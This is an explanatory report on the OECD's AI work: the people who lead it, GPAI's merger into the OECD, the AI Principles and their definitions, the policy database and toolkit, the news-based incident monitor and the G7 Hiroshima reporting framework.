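# Karine Perset and the OECD's AI division

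## Who runs the OECD's work on AI

Karine Perset is deputy head of the Division on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). She was acting head of the division for a time, and Sara Rendtorff-Smith has headed it since January 2026. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 38 member countries. It gathers economic and social data, compares its members' policies and gives governments a place to agree on common standards. It has worked on AI since 2016. It produced the first intergovernmental standard on AI (the OECD AI Principles of 2019), opened an online observatory of AI policies called OECD.AI, and merged its AI work with another international body, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI).

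Both belong to the OECD's Secretariat, the permanent staff who do the research, write the drafts and organise the meetings. Governments decide the OECD's position on AI.

### What the OECD can ask of a government

Twenty governments signed the OECD's founding treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960). Under it, every act of the organisation comes from a Council on which all members sit. Each member has one vote, and the Council normally acts by mutual agreement, so one objection can stop a proposal. If a member abstains, the others can still go ahead, but the decision doesn't bind that member.

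Under the treaty, the Council appoints the Secretary-General for five years. The Secretary-General may put proposals to any OECD body and hires the staff, who may "neither seek nor receive instructions" from any government, so a single ministry cannot tell an OECD analyst what to conclude. But the Council approves the staffing plan and the annual budget, which means the governments together can decline to pay for the analysis.

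The Council has two main instruments, Decisions and Recommendations, which the notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe. A Decision legally binds every member that did not abstain. A Recommendation is a political commitment without legal force, with an expectation that the governments accepting it (the Adherents, who need not be OECD members) "will do their best" to carry it out. The AI Principles are a Recommendation, so a government that ignores them breaks no OECD law. The follow-up consists of periodic reports to the Council on how Adherents are implementing the text.

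Committees of government delegates sit between the Council and the staff. The committee responsible for AI is the Digital Policy Committee, which goes back to a committee on information, computer and communications policy that the Council set up in 1982, according to the OECD's (2024) terms of reference for AI experts. In 2022 the committee created a Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO). In documents from 2018 and 2019, AIGO instead refers to an informal group of outside experts who helped scope the AI Principles.

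### The division and its staff

The division belongs to the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, whose deputy director, Audrey Plonk, oversees AI along with digital policy, data, security and connectivity. Plonk came from Intel, where she was senior director of global security policy, and headed the OECD's Digital Economy Policy Division from 2019 to 2023, according to the OECD's *Audrey Plonk* page. AI was once a unit within that division. RegHorizon's undated biography, *Karine Perset*, lists Perset as the unit's head. It mentions OECD.AI, so it must date from 2020 or later.

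Perset, who is Franco-American, studied economics at the University of Westminster, then took master's degrees in telecommunications and in international economics at Université Paris Dauphine. She was counsellor to the OECD's directors for science, technology and industry, and then advised the Governmental Advisory Committee of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. At ICANN, as in much of her present job, she worked as staff for a committee of governments. She also researched internet governance and internet intermediaries. She has worked on AI since about 2016, when the OECD held its first forum on the technology.

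By late 2024 the OECD had a separate AI division. GPAI (2025), the summary record of a ministerial meeting held in Belgrade on 4 December 2024, names Perset as its acting head, and a Singapore conference page dated 26 April, SCAI's *Karine PERSET* (2025), gives her the same title. The OECD's *Karine Perset* page now lists her as deputy head. The *Karine Laurence PERSET* page on the OECD's events site still lists her as acting head, which is out of date.

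Rendtorff-Smith, who is Danish, was chief policy adviser on technology, peace and security at Denmark's mission to the United Nations in New York just before she joined the OECD. She also covered the Middle East and North Africa for the mission and served as its deputy spokesperson. The OECD's *Sara Rendtorff-Smith* page describes nearly two decades in humanitarian work, peacekeeping and development, including long periods in the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan. She also led applied research on data-driven governance and AI policy at MIT.

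On paper, Rendtorff-Smith's job and Perset's overlap almost entirely. The OECD describes both as overseeing OECD.AI, GPAI, the network of experts and the Global Forum on Emerging Technologies, which discusses technologies at an earlier stage than AI. It also lists quantum and immersive technologies in Rendtorff-Smith's remit. The arrangement seems to put a newcomer with diplomatic experience in charge and a long-serving specialist second, though the job descriptions do not show how the two divide the work.

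Perset's colleague Luis Aranda was in the Secretariat's delegation at the Belgrade meeting. Another colleague, Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud, came from the International Chamber of Commerce in August 2020 to lead GPAI's secretariat and now heads the unit for emerging digital technologies, according to the OECD's *Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud* page.

Staff also publish under their own names. Perset's page lists the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, which sorts them by the people they affect and by their economic context, data, model and task. She and Rendtorff-Smith both contribute to the observatory's blog, the AI Wonk. The site carries a disclaimer that such opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the OECD, GPAI or their members. A signed post is therefore evidence of what its author thinks, and a government may well disagree with it.

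### Why GPAI began as a separate body

GPAI grew out of a Canadian and French plan for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC. Andrew Wyckoff describes its origins in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024). Every G7 member except the United States backed the plan at the Biarritz summit in 2019. The United States agreed to support it in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. It did so on condition that the name change, because the Trump administration did not want it to recall the climate panel. The United States also favoured hosting the body at the OECD and suggested the AI Principles as its foundation.

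GPAI started in June 2020 with 14 countries and the European Union. Its secretariat was at the OECD, but Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, so two nationally funded centres, CEIMIA in Montreal and Inria in Paris, ran the expert working groups. A third centre, in Tokyo, came later. According to Wyckoff, other members felt that Canada and France controlled the substance of its work.

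Funding was also difficult, because governments find it very hard to pay another government's research centre and GPAI had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Staff turned over quickly. The experts had joined expecting to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere and that GPAI should supply practical tools. Wyckoff blames that misunderstanding for the experts' frustration and for "a dearth of useful outputs".

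Wyckoff is not a neutral source. He directed the OECD directorate that hosted GPAI, according to his Brookings profile, *Andrew Wyckoff*, and his account flatters the OECD, which took in GPAI. But what happened next is consistent with the budget trouble he describes.

### The merger of 2024

The hosting arrangement rested on a memorandum between Canada, France and the OECD that ran out in December 2023. Members negotiated over a replacement that year and failed to agree. In the concept note for the merger, GPAI (2024) sets out the steps that followed:

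- Members extended the hosting by six months, to 30 June 2024, and formed a working group, at first of 18 members, which met five times between January and May.
- On 7 March the group offered GPAI's Executive Council two options: keep the existing structure with a secretariat outside the OECD, or create a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint body.
- On 26 June, four days before the extension ended, the Executive Council approved the detailed terms and sent them to ministers.

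Ministers announced the "integrated partnership" at their meeting in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024. It brought together all 38 OECD members and six other countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The name caused enough confusion that the Belgrade Declaration (GPAI, 2024) confirmed in December that the body's official name is just "the GPAI".

The terms put every member on an "equal footing", whether or not it belongs to the OECD. Countries outside the OECD pay EUR 20,000 a year, compared with EUR 54,000 for a contribution to the old secretariat. The OECD's core budget covers most of the remaining costs, and OECD rules govern procedure, finance and data protection.

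### Who decides now

The main working body is the Plenary, where all members sit. It meets at least twice a year and, by consensus, adopts the programme of work, admits new members and approves publications. A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's work but makes no decisions. About once a year, ministers meet as the GPAI Council to give general direction. Business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community attend as observers who can speak but have no say in decisions.

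For a typical report, the Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts. The outline goes to the Steering Group and then to the Plenary for comment. The Secretariat then writes the full text, and the Plenary approves and declassifies it, which is the OECD's term for releasing it to the public. The report can carry both the GPAI and OECD logos only after that, so the two logos together show that governments agreed to its contents. Experts and the three centres may also run projects outside the official programme, without money from its budget and under a separate "affiliated" brand, after members have had three weeks to comment.

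At the Belgrade meeting, the need for consensus kept one proposed addition out of the declaration. The ministers in New Delhi had reaffirmed both the OECD's AI standard and the rival one from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Five months later, in Belgrade, a delegation asked for the new declaration to mention UNESCO's text. According to GPAI, the chair kept to the negotiated wording because the members were "not fully aligned" on including it. All the delegations then supported the declaration, though one still needed time for approval at home.

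The OECD set up its informal Network of Experts on AI, ONE AI, in February 2020, and OECD members, partner countries and the four stakeholder groups nominated its participants. GPAI had a separate Multistakeholder Experts Group. The two have since merged into one community of more than 500 people, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Member governments nominate experts as the work requires, and the Secretariat may invite others to balance disciplines, regions, sectors and gender. The concept note proposed no limit on how long an expert may serve. Experts advise, and the chairs of their working groups attend the Plenary, but governments still approve the texts, which settles the old quarrel over GPAI's mission in their favour.

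### Was the merger a good idea?

The practical case for merging GPAI into the OECD's work is strong, because one secretariat costs less than two and by 2024 the OECD's expert groups were already producing the kind of practical tools that governments had wanted from GPAI. In his Brookings commentary, Wyckoff estimates that any new international body needs five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. GPAI never had that funding. The OECD gained a forum in which India and Brazil are full members. India had its own reasons to agree. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024) reported that New Delhi wanted more developing countries in the group, less dominance by EU states and an end to duplicated effort.

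The opposing concern is independence, which the members had raised themselves. The New Delhi declaration of July 2024 (GPAI, 2024) cites a pledge from the previous year's summit to strengthen the partnership's "unique and independent identity", but also announces that the partnership will operate jointly with the OECD. Some unease also showed during the drafting, when one member asked late in the talks for further clarification of the equal footing and of who would oversee the budget.

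Equal footing gives countries outside the OECD considerable influence within GPAI. Any member can block a decision, so India can hold up the work programme, and non-OECD countries have shared the chair, Serbia in 2025 and Singapore at the GPAI Council of February 2026. But these countries have no seat on the OECD Council, which adopts the overall budget, including GPAI's. Only the OECD Council can amend the AI Principles on which GPAI is based, so India has no vote on the standard that GPAI's work programme exists to promote.

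GPAI's entry rules have also become stricter. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), an applicant that had not adhered to the OECD Recommendation could instead endorse a separate list of principles. The list copied the OECD's wording, but a country could accept it without signing up to an OECD instrument. New applicants now have to adhere to the Recommendation itself. They must also show a proactive role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights", be able to nominate qualified experts, and get the agreement of every existing member.

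Two countries, Malta and Saudi Arabia, have joined on these terms. GPAI (2026) welcomed them at the Council meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, which brought the membership to 46 countries plus the European Union. Saudi Arabia's admission suggests that members do not read the human rights condition very strictly. Growth has still been slow. Firstpost had reported plans for 65 members by February 2025, but the partnership was 19 short a year later. Of the 46 member countries, 38 also belong to the OECD.

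## Setting a standard for AI and tracking what governments do

In May 2018, the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group to scope what became the OECD AI Principles. More than 50 people joined from government, industry, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. According to the OECD, they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then turned their final document into a draft Recommendation and approved it at a special meeting in March. Ministers adopted the text on 22 May 2019. A month later, G20 leaders at their Osaka summit welcomed a set of "G20 AI Principles" drawn from it. The G20 includes China and Russia, which have no seat on the OECD Council.

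The process took a year, which is quick for a text that any member could have blocked. It probably helped that the principles are so general.

### What the principles ask for

Five principles address "AI actors", the organisations and people who build, deploy or operate AI systems. In plain words, they should:

1. Use AI for the benefit of people and the planet, for example to reduce inequality.
2. Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy, and keep human oversight possible.
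3. Be open about what a system can and cannot do, tell people when they are dealing with one, and give anyone it harms enough information to challenge the result.
4. Keep systems robust, secure and safe for as long as they are in use.
5. Take responsibility for how a system works, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage its risks at every stage.

Another five recommendations address governments:

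1. Invest in AI research and in open datasets, and encourage private investment.
2. Widen access to data, computing power, networks and know-how.
3. Let developers test AI in controlled settings, review existing rules and make them fit together with those of other countries.
4. Teach people to use AI, and support workers it displaces.
5. Cooperate internationally, including on technical standards and comparable statistics.

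Many of the duties are qualified. Developers owe people an explanation of how a system reached a decision only "where feasible and useful", and safeguards need only be "appropriate to the context". These qualifications leave developers to judge for themselves how much is enough, and an outsider could not test a company's compliance without more detailed rules. Some latitude is sensible, since a music recommender does not need as much paperwork as a medical device.

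### What counts as an AI system

The definition of an AI system has probably spread more widely than the principles. The OECD Council replaced the 2019 version on 8 November 2023, after ChatGPT and similar systems made it look dated. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a definition close to the new one.

| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Defined by humans | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
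| Operation | Makes outputs | Infers from input how to generate outputs | Infers from input how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content |
| Environment influenced | Real or virtual | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual |
| Autonomy and change | Varying autonomy | Varying autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment | Varying autonomy by design; may adapt after deployment |

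Perset co-wrote the OECD (2023) post explaining the update. The committee approved a longer explanatory memorandum that December.

Read literally, the 2019 definition covers a program that refuses a housing benefit to anyone who earns above a set limit, because people set the objective, a machine makes the decision, and the decision affects the real world. It also covers a great deal of other ordinary software. The word "infers" narrows the definition. A programmer has already fixed which incomes qualify, so the benefit program has nothing to infer and, on the most natural reading, is not AI. The boundary is still blurred, because some older AI systems chain together hundreds of hand-written rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down, and that can reasonably be called inference.

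A chatbot's developers never wrote down most of its objectives. It picked up its tendencies from human text and from people's ratings of its answers, so "implicit objectives" describes them better than "human-defined objectives". A language model produces a poem by predicting one word after another, but the poem itself is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. Adding "content" to the definition's list of outputs made clear that such text is covered.

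"Adaptiveness" refers to systems that continue to change after release, such as a recommender that keeps learning from its users' clicks. The OECD says only that systems "vary" in adaptiveness, so a chatbot whose model stays frozen after training still counts as an AI system.

The definition in the EU's AI Act is worded much like the OECD's, but it helps determine whether companies have legal duties for their products. The Act's preamble therefore excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, an exclusion the OECD's definition lacks. Even so, the law firm White & Case finds that the Act's wording leaves "room for substantial doubt". The European Commission issued non-binding guidelines on the definition in February 2025.

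### The revision of May 2024

The definition was the urgent part. Ministers revised the principles themselves on 3 May 2024, following a review of their first five years.

The most important addition for safety is in the fourth principle. If a system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, people should be able to override it, repair it or take it out of service safely. This depends on someone noticing the behaviour in time, and the OECD did not specify who should have the power to intervene. Safeguards under the second principle now also have to cover uses outside a system's intended purpose, whether deliberate or accidental. That matters most for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose.

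Two clauses of the text deal with misinformation. Under one, AI actors should address false information that AI amplifies. Under the other, mechanisms should protect the integrity of information "where technically feasible". Both clauses also call for respect for freedom of expression. Limiting misinformation can conflict with free expression, and because the text does not rank these aims, governments that disagree about online speech could all sign it.

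The changes on business conduct are more concrete. The OECD moved traceability and risk management into the accountability principle and added that companies should work with their suppliers, users and others affected to manage risks. A firm that builds a product on another company's model is now expected to help deal with the model's faults. The listed risks now include harm to labour rights and intellectual property.

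The environmental change is small. The first principle already mentioned "protecting natural environments", and ministers added "environmental sustainability" to the list of goals but included no measure of energy or water use. The addition on cooperation between jurisdictions responds to the growing number of national AI rules. Under it, governments should make their rules "interoperable", so that a company that complies in one country does not have to start over in the next.

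Ministers also set the timetable for future reviews. The next report to the Council is due within five years of the revision, by May 2029, and after that the committee may wait up to ten years between reports. That is a long time in AI, given that the 2019 definition lasted four and a half years.

### Where the wording has ended up

By the time of the revision, 47 governments, counting the EU, had adhered (OECD, 2024). Adhering requires little of a government, so what they wrote afterwards is better evidence of influence. In its report to the Council on the first five years, the OECD (2024) says the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention use its definition, and finds its principles reflected in the cross-sector principles of Israel and the United Kingdom. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye built on them in national strategies or governance frameworks.

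This is the OECD's assessment of its own work, but readers can check much of it by comparing the texts. The drafters of Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, seem to have borrowed from both the 2019 and 2023 definitions. In the translation given by the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an AI system "infers results" with various levels of "autonomy and adaptability", which is close to the 2023 definition. It influences "real and virtual environments" for "a given goal", which is closer to the 2019 one.

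Other rule-makers also influenced the OECD. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD revised its definition expecting the EU to adopt it, and the OECD changed "real" to "physical" partly to align with other international processes. Shared wording makes it easier for a company or a court to compare two laws, but each government still has to provide its own penalties and inspectors.

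### How a policy enters the database

The OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory, OECD.AI, to track what governments do with the principles. The launch took place on 26 and 27 February 2020, at the first meeting of the OECD's network of experts. At the launch, Makiko Yamada, a Japanese vice-minister, said that officials discussing a policy need comparable material from other countries. Michael Schoenstein, who headed a strategic foresight unit in the German government, argued there that nobody could measure whether policies worked without a shared understanding of AI.

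The observatory's central resource is a database of national policies, which the OECD developed jointly with the European Commission, according to the leaflet *A platform to share and shape AI policies*. Each government appoints one or more "national contact points", officials who enter its policies through an online survey. Under the OECD guidance of February 2023, an official would:

- place the policy under one of three headings: coordination across government, action on the five recommendations, or regulation for trustworthy AI;
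- choose at least one of 25 policy instruments, such as a national strategy or an AI-related regulation;
- record which AI Principles it addresses, its budget, any private funding and whether anyone has evaluated it.

Officials could leave a mandatory question blank if they had no answer, provided they told the Secretariat.

In 2025 the OECD replaced the database with a redesigned version, the Policy Navigator. New submissions now appear on the site at once, and OECD analysts and the contact points review them afterwards. In the questions and answers for the OECD's *AI Policy Toolkit*, staff describe the entries as vetted by both groups. However, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, the Secretariat does not vet submissions for effectiveness, so an entry is evidence that a policy exists but little evidence of whether it works.

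In South Korea, for example, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Navigator's entry, the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dates from 1 July 2026, more than five months after the law took effect. An OECD analyst, not a Korean official, added the entry and updated it nine days later.

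The summary is useful because it covers the merging of 19 bills, the science minister's power to draw up a master plan every three years, and the transparency and safety duties of operators of high-risk and generative AI. The coding is weaker. The analyst filed a national statute under "Other AI policy initiatives, programmes and projects" and didn't label it as binding, so someone filtering the database for binding law could miss one of the most important AI laws in Asia. The analyst also ranks Korea as the second country to enact such legislation, after the EU's Act and an American executive order, which is not legislation and which President Trump had revoked in January 2025.

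Ontario's entry was also late, like Korea's. The province brought a law on AI in public bodies into force in January 2025, and an analyst added the OECD's entry on it, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), in September 2026.

### What the count of policies measures

The database held over 600 policies from 60 countries and the EU in 2021. By January 2024 it held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and the OECD documentation for the toolkit released in June 2026 gives a total of 2,297 from more than 80.

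The number of initiatives more than doubled in about two and a half years, while the number of jurisdictions rose by roughly a seventh. Governments have certainly been busy, but OECD staff also collected missing initiatives before releasing the toolkit, so that each policy area would have enough examples. The initiatives also vary greatly in scale. On the OECD page for Canada, the national AI strategy of June 2026 and a tool that Statistics Canada uses to translate old statistical code into newer programming languages each count as one initiative.

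Susan Aaronson of George Washington University examined the database as of August 2022, when it covered 62 governments. In *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, part of a paper published in 2023, she reports that Argentina had entered its national plan twice and Germany its research centres twice. Italy had listed a supercomputing centre with a start date of 1969. Portugal had submitted a programme for simplifying administrative procedures, which had no visible connection to AI. Aaronson found the OECD's categories unclear and made her own, though she conceded that hers might look arbitrary too.

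Her more serious finding is that only four of 814 programmes had an evaluation, according to the paper's *Executive Summary*. Governments may have evaluated programmes without telling the OECD, so the true number could be higher, but it would have to be much higher to be reassuring. *Analysis finds most countries are failing to report*, from the Elliott School of International Affairs, adds that some entries did not match what governments reported on their own websites and that some links were dead.

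Aaronson also counted only 41 initiatives, about five percent, with a word such as "trust" or "ethical" in the title, but this is a weaker measure. The OECD put 170 initiatives under its values-based principles, including Canada's directive on automated decisions, which plainly belongs there whatever its title.

The OECD partly agrees with her about evaluation. In its 2024 report, it describes mechanisms for monitoring and evaluating national strategies as "still rare" and expects them to spread as the strategies mature. Yet in the same report it says the "wealth of policy initiatives" demonstrates governments' commitment to the principles. That inference is too generous, because the database would list a dozen announced programmes even if the government had funded only two and enforced none. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which publishes its own index, sees a similar gap between what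 governments promise and what they do. In 2025, Tech Policy Press' *Key findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* reported the center's conclusion that there was near-global consensus on principles for AI, despite problems with implementation and enforcement.

### Scoring countries without ranking them

The OECD.AI Index is meant to measure more than the number of policies. The OECD had hoped to use it in the 2024 review of the principles but did not publish it until 19 February 2026, after an expert group met eight times over two years. It covers the 38 member countries and has five components, one for each recommendation to governments.

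In the technical paper, the OECD (2026) describes how it combines 28 indicators into a composite. Staff first make the data comparable and fill gaps with estimates. They convert the indicators to a common scale, because money invested and numbers of policies come in different units. Then they weight each indicator and add up the results. The choice of weights matters in any such index, because a country with large private investment and little regulation will do well or badly depending on which counts for more.

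The OECD says the index is "not intended as a country ranking" and does not measure implementation in absolute terms. It also warns against reading much into year-to-year changes, since the indicators themselves may change. These cautions are fair, though readers can still easily rank the 38 scores. A bigger limitation is that the components are based only on the recommendations to governments, so a high score does not show that companies in a country explain their systems' decisions or can switch them off safely.

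### The AI Policy Toolkit

The OECD released the first version of its AI Policy Toolkit on 2 June 2026 to help officials decide how to address their country's weaknesses in AI, such as limited computing power. This version has a questionnaire and a search tool, and the OECD plans to add factsheets on good practice.

The questionnaire covers six areas: governance, research and investment, energy and computing, data, adoption, and skills. For each policy, an official answers "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes/Implemented", and the toolkit produces a list of gaps. Each area takes 15 to 30 minutes. The OECD used these areas instead of the ten principles because officials in its workshops did not want a compliance audit. It also keeps the answers private, so governments can be candid, but the public gets no new evidence on which governments are carrying out the principles. Because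 "no" and "don't know" are a single option, the toolkit may list a policy as missing when the official just didn't know about it.

The search tool then finds examples from other countries, preferably in the same region. Three language models classify each document by whether it deals with the policy. If at least two classify it as relevant with enough confidence, the example goes in without human review, and OECD analysts decide the doubtful cases. The OECD has not yet calibrated the models against a fixed set of human decisions. Users can also ask questions about a single document and see the answer next to the page it came from, which is a sensible precaution against invented answers.

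The toolkit takes most of its examples from the Navigator and shares its weaknesses. Coverage is thinner for poorer countries, which are the most likely to need help. The OECD left a policy out of the first questionnaire if it had no relevant example of it, so a government cannot use the questionnaire to find a gap that no other country has filled. No one has vetted the examples for effectiveness, so an official may copy a policy that failed in another country.

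The OECD held four regional workshops and 14 interviews while designing the toolkit, but released it without testing it from start to finish. It scheduled beta tests for the second half of 2026. Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, which hosted one of the workshops, wrote in an OECD post the day after the release that she expected to be able to point within a year to concrete cases in which the toolkit had moved a country "from principle to practice".

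## Collecting reports of AI incidents and of company safety practices

The policy database covers what governments do. The division learns about harm caused by AI mainly from news reports, and about companies' safety practices from the companies' own answers to a questionnaire.

### What counts as an incident or a hazard

The OECD set up an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023, and member governments approved its definitions in March 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

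- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes the financial and electoral systems;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. If a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, that is an incident. If the pedestrian dies, it is a serious incident. If the car stops just in time, the near miss is a hazard. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

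The definitions are very broad. An incident can happen before anyone uses the system, such as when a developer trains a model on copyrighted text without permission. Hazards include near misses and "AI-related risks", and a risk can exist even if nothing has happened. Each country can decide which of these events to deal with and what it considers serious. Other researchers use other definitions, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the term as of July 2025.

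### From news article to published entry

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) applies these definitions to the news every day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
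2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. An "incident" with three articles becomes a hazard if two of them describe only a hazard.
4. A third model, o3-mini, uses articles from three highly ranked outlets to write a title and summary and to fill in details such as the country and type of harm.
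5. The software finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belong together.

None of these steps includes a human check, and the OECD warns that it does not verify the news reports. The OECD has used this method since November 2024.

The results are uneven. On 3 December 2026, the OECD's *AIM* listed three incidents and six hazards for the previous day. Five of the hazards were warnings or advice. Elon Musk had warned of human extinction, the Greek prime minister had warned students about deepfakes, and a Swiss regulator had warned banks about cyberattacks. The US National Security Agency's warning about encryption was more concrete, since it concerned weaknesses that AI had already found. The definition includes risks, so the software was not clearly wrong to list the others, but the number of hazards partly reflects how often people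 issue warnings about AI.

In the fifth, a British minister advised people to keep two bank accounts. According to the entry's summary, an AI-assisted cyberattack had already disrupted welfare and pension services, yet the software labelled the event a hazard because the news was about the advice.

The incidents also need careful interpretation. One was a lawsuit in which the Dutch company Icecat accuses OpenAI of copying its product database, so the harm is still only alleged. Another was Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which dates from 2025. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate entries. Some entries do not describe a single event. The OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), for example, covers a year's growth in deepfakes.

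### Are AI incidents becoming more common?

AIM recorded 92 incidents and hazards a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025. Some of that increase is surely real, because many more people now use AI, and deepfakes have become cheap to make. TIME found that reports of malicious use, particularly scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022, faster than any other kind.

But AIM can only find what journalists write about. As newspapers assign more reporters to AI, they will cover minor cases they would have ignored in 2022, and the count will rise even if the number of harmful events stays the same. The change of method in November 2024 may also have affected the trend, since the OECD is still reclassifying older entries.

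AIM's developers have tried to correct for the growth in coverage. Their conference talk *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reported that incidents were increasing in number but stable as a share of all AI news events. By December 2026 the AIM site described the share as falling. This is useful evidence against treating the raw count as a measure of danger, but the share is not a good measure either, because a month full of stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower it without making anyone safer. To measure risk, the OECD would need to compare harm with how much people use AI, and news reports cannot provide that comparison.

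The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks whether each theme's share of the coverage is growing or shrinking.

The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, is much smaller than AIM. Its incident numbers had passed 1,240 by late 2025, while AIM had about 19,565 entries in December 2026. People review each incident before adding it, and editors can connect cases that are years apart. For example, they have been linking reports of "Quantum AI", an investment fraud that began around 2020 and has reached many countries, under a single incident. AIM's software would probably split such a case into many entries. Like AIM, the database draws on press reports, so it misses harm that nobody has publicised. It is better for studying particular cases, while AIM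 is more useful for quickly seeing what the world's media are covering.

### A standard form for incidents

News reports seldom explain which system failed or why, so the OECD also designed a common reporting framework, in effect a standard form. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) gathered 88 possible criteria from four sources, including AIM, the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal on product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others.

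Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting it, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and its developer are optional. This lets victims file a report when they don't know which product harmed them, but it also means a valid report may be of little use to a regulator.

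A fraud described in the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* shows the difficulty. Scammers used deepfake videos and AI-generated images to convince a woman that she was in contact with Brad Pitt, and she gave them 830,000 euros. That account is enough to fill in some of the form:

| Criterion | Answer |
|---|---|
| AI system's connection to the incident (mandatory) | Intentional misuse, to deceive the victim |
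| Severity (mandatory) | Incident, arguably serious |
| Type of harm (mandatory) | Economic and psychological |
| Amount of harm | 830,000 euros |
| Action taken | Authorities are trying to recover the money |
| Country | Blank |
| Name and version of the AI system | Blank |
| Developer or deployer | Blank |
| Role of the model or its training data | Blank |
| Steps to reproduce the incident | Blank |

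A longer press report could add the country, but it is less likely to identify the image generator, which perhaps only the scammers could name. Without the generator's name, a regulator cannot tell whether the tool lacked a safeguard against imitating celebrities or the scammers got around one.

The OECD planned to test the form by letting people submit incidents directly to AIM, but it was still developing the submission process in December 2026. Perset and colleagues also encouraged national authorities to try the framework but named none that had done so. No government appears to have adopted it since.

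### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In May 2023 the G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process in response to the rapid spread of generative AI, and that year they issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. G7 ministers agreed in Trento in March 2024 to monitor how organisations apply the code, and the G7 asked the OECD to work out how to do this.

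The OECD tested a questionnaire in the summer of 2024. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* puts the pilot at 20 organisations in 10 countries. The OECD launched the final version on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris AI summit. It had 39 questions under seven themes:

1. identifying and evaluating risks;
2. managing risks and keeping information secure;
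3. publishing what AI systems can and cannot do;
4. internal governance and the handling of incidents;
5. helping people identify AI-generated content;
6. research and investment in safety;
7. using AI to benefit people and the world.

Twenty-five organisations reported in 2025. The OECD (2025) analysed the 20 reports it had by September and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test their systems. These included adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and using AI tools to study how models behave. Larger technology firms tended to be ahead, but because the analysis relies on what companies wrote, this may partly reflect that large firms have more staff to write reports.

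Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, pointed out that answers varied greatly, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) carried out a fuller review in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reading 24 reports, collecting 110 survey responses and holding interviews. Their findings are critical, although some of the team had ties to the OECD. Karen Kornbluh is a former US ambassador to the organisation, and Elham Tabassi co-chaired its expert group on incidents.

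Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a model. Many did not distinguish between what they already did and what they planned to do. The organisations described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. These gaps were partly due to the questions, many of which were only about whether an organisation did something.

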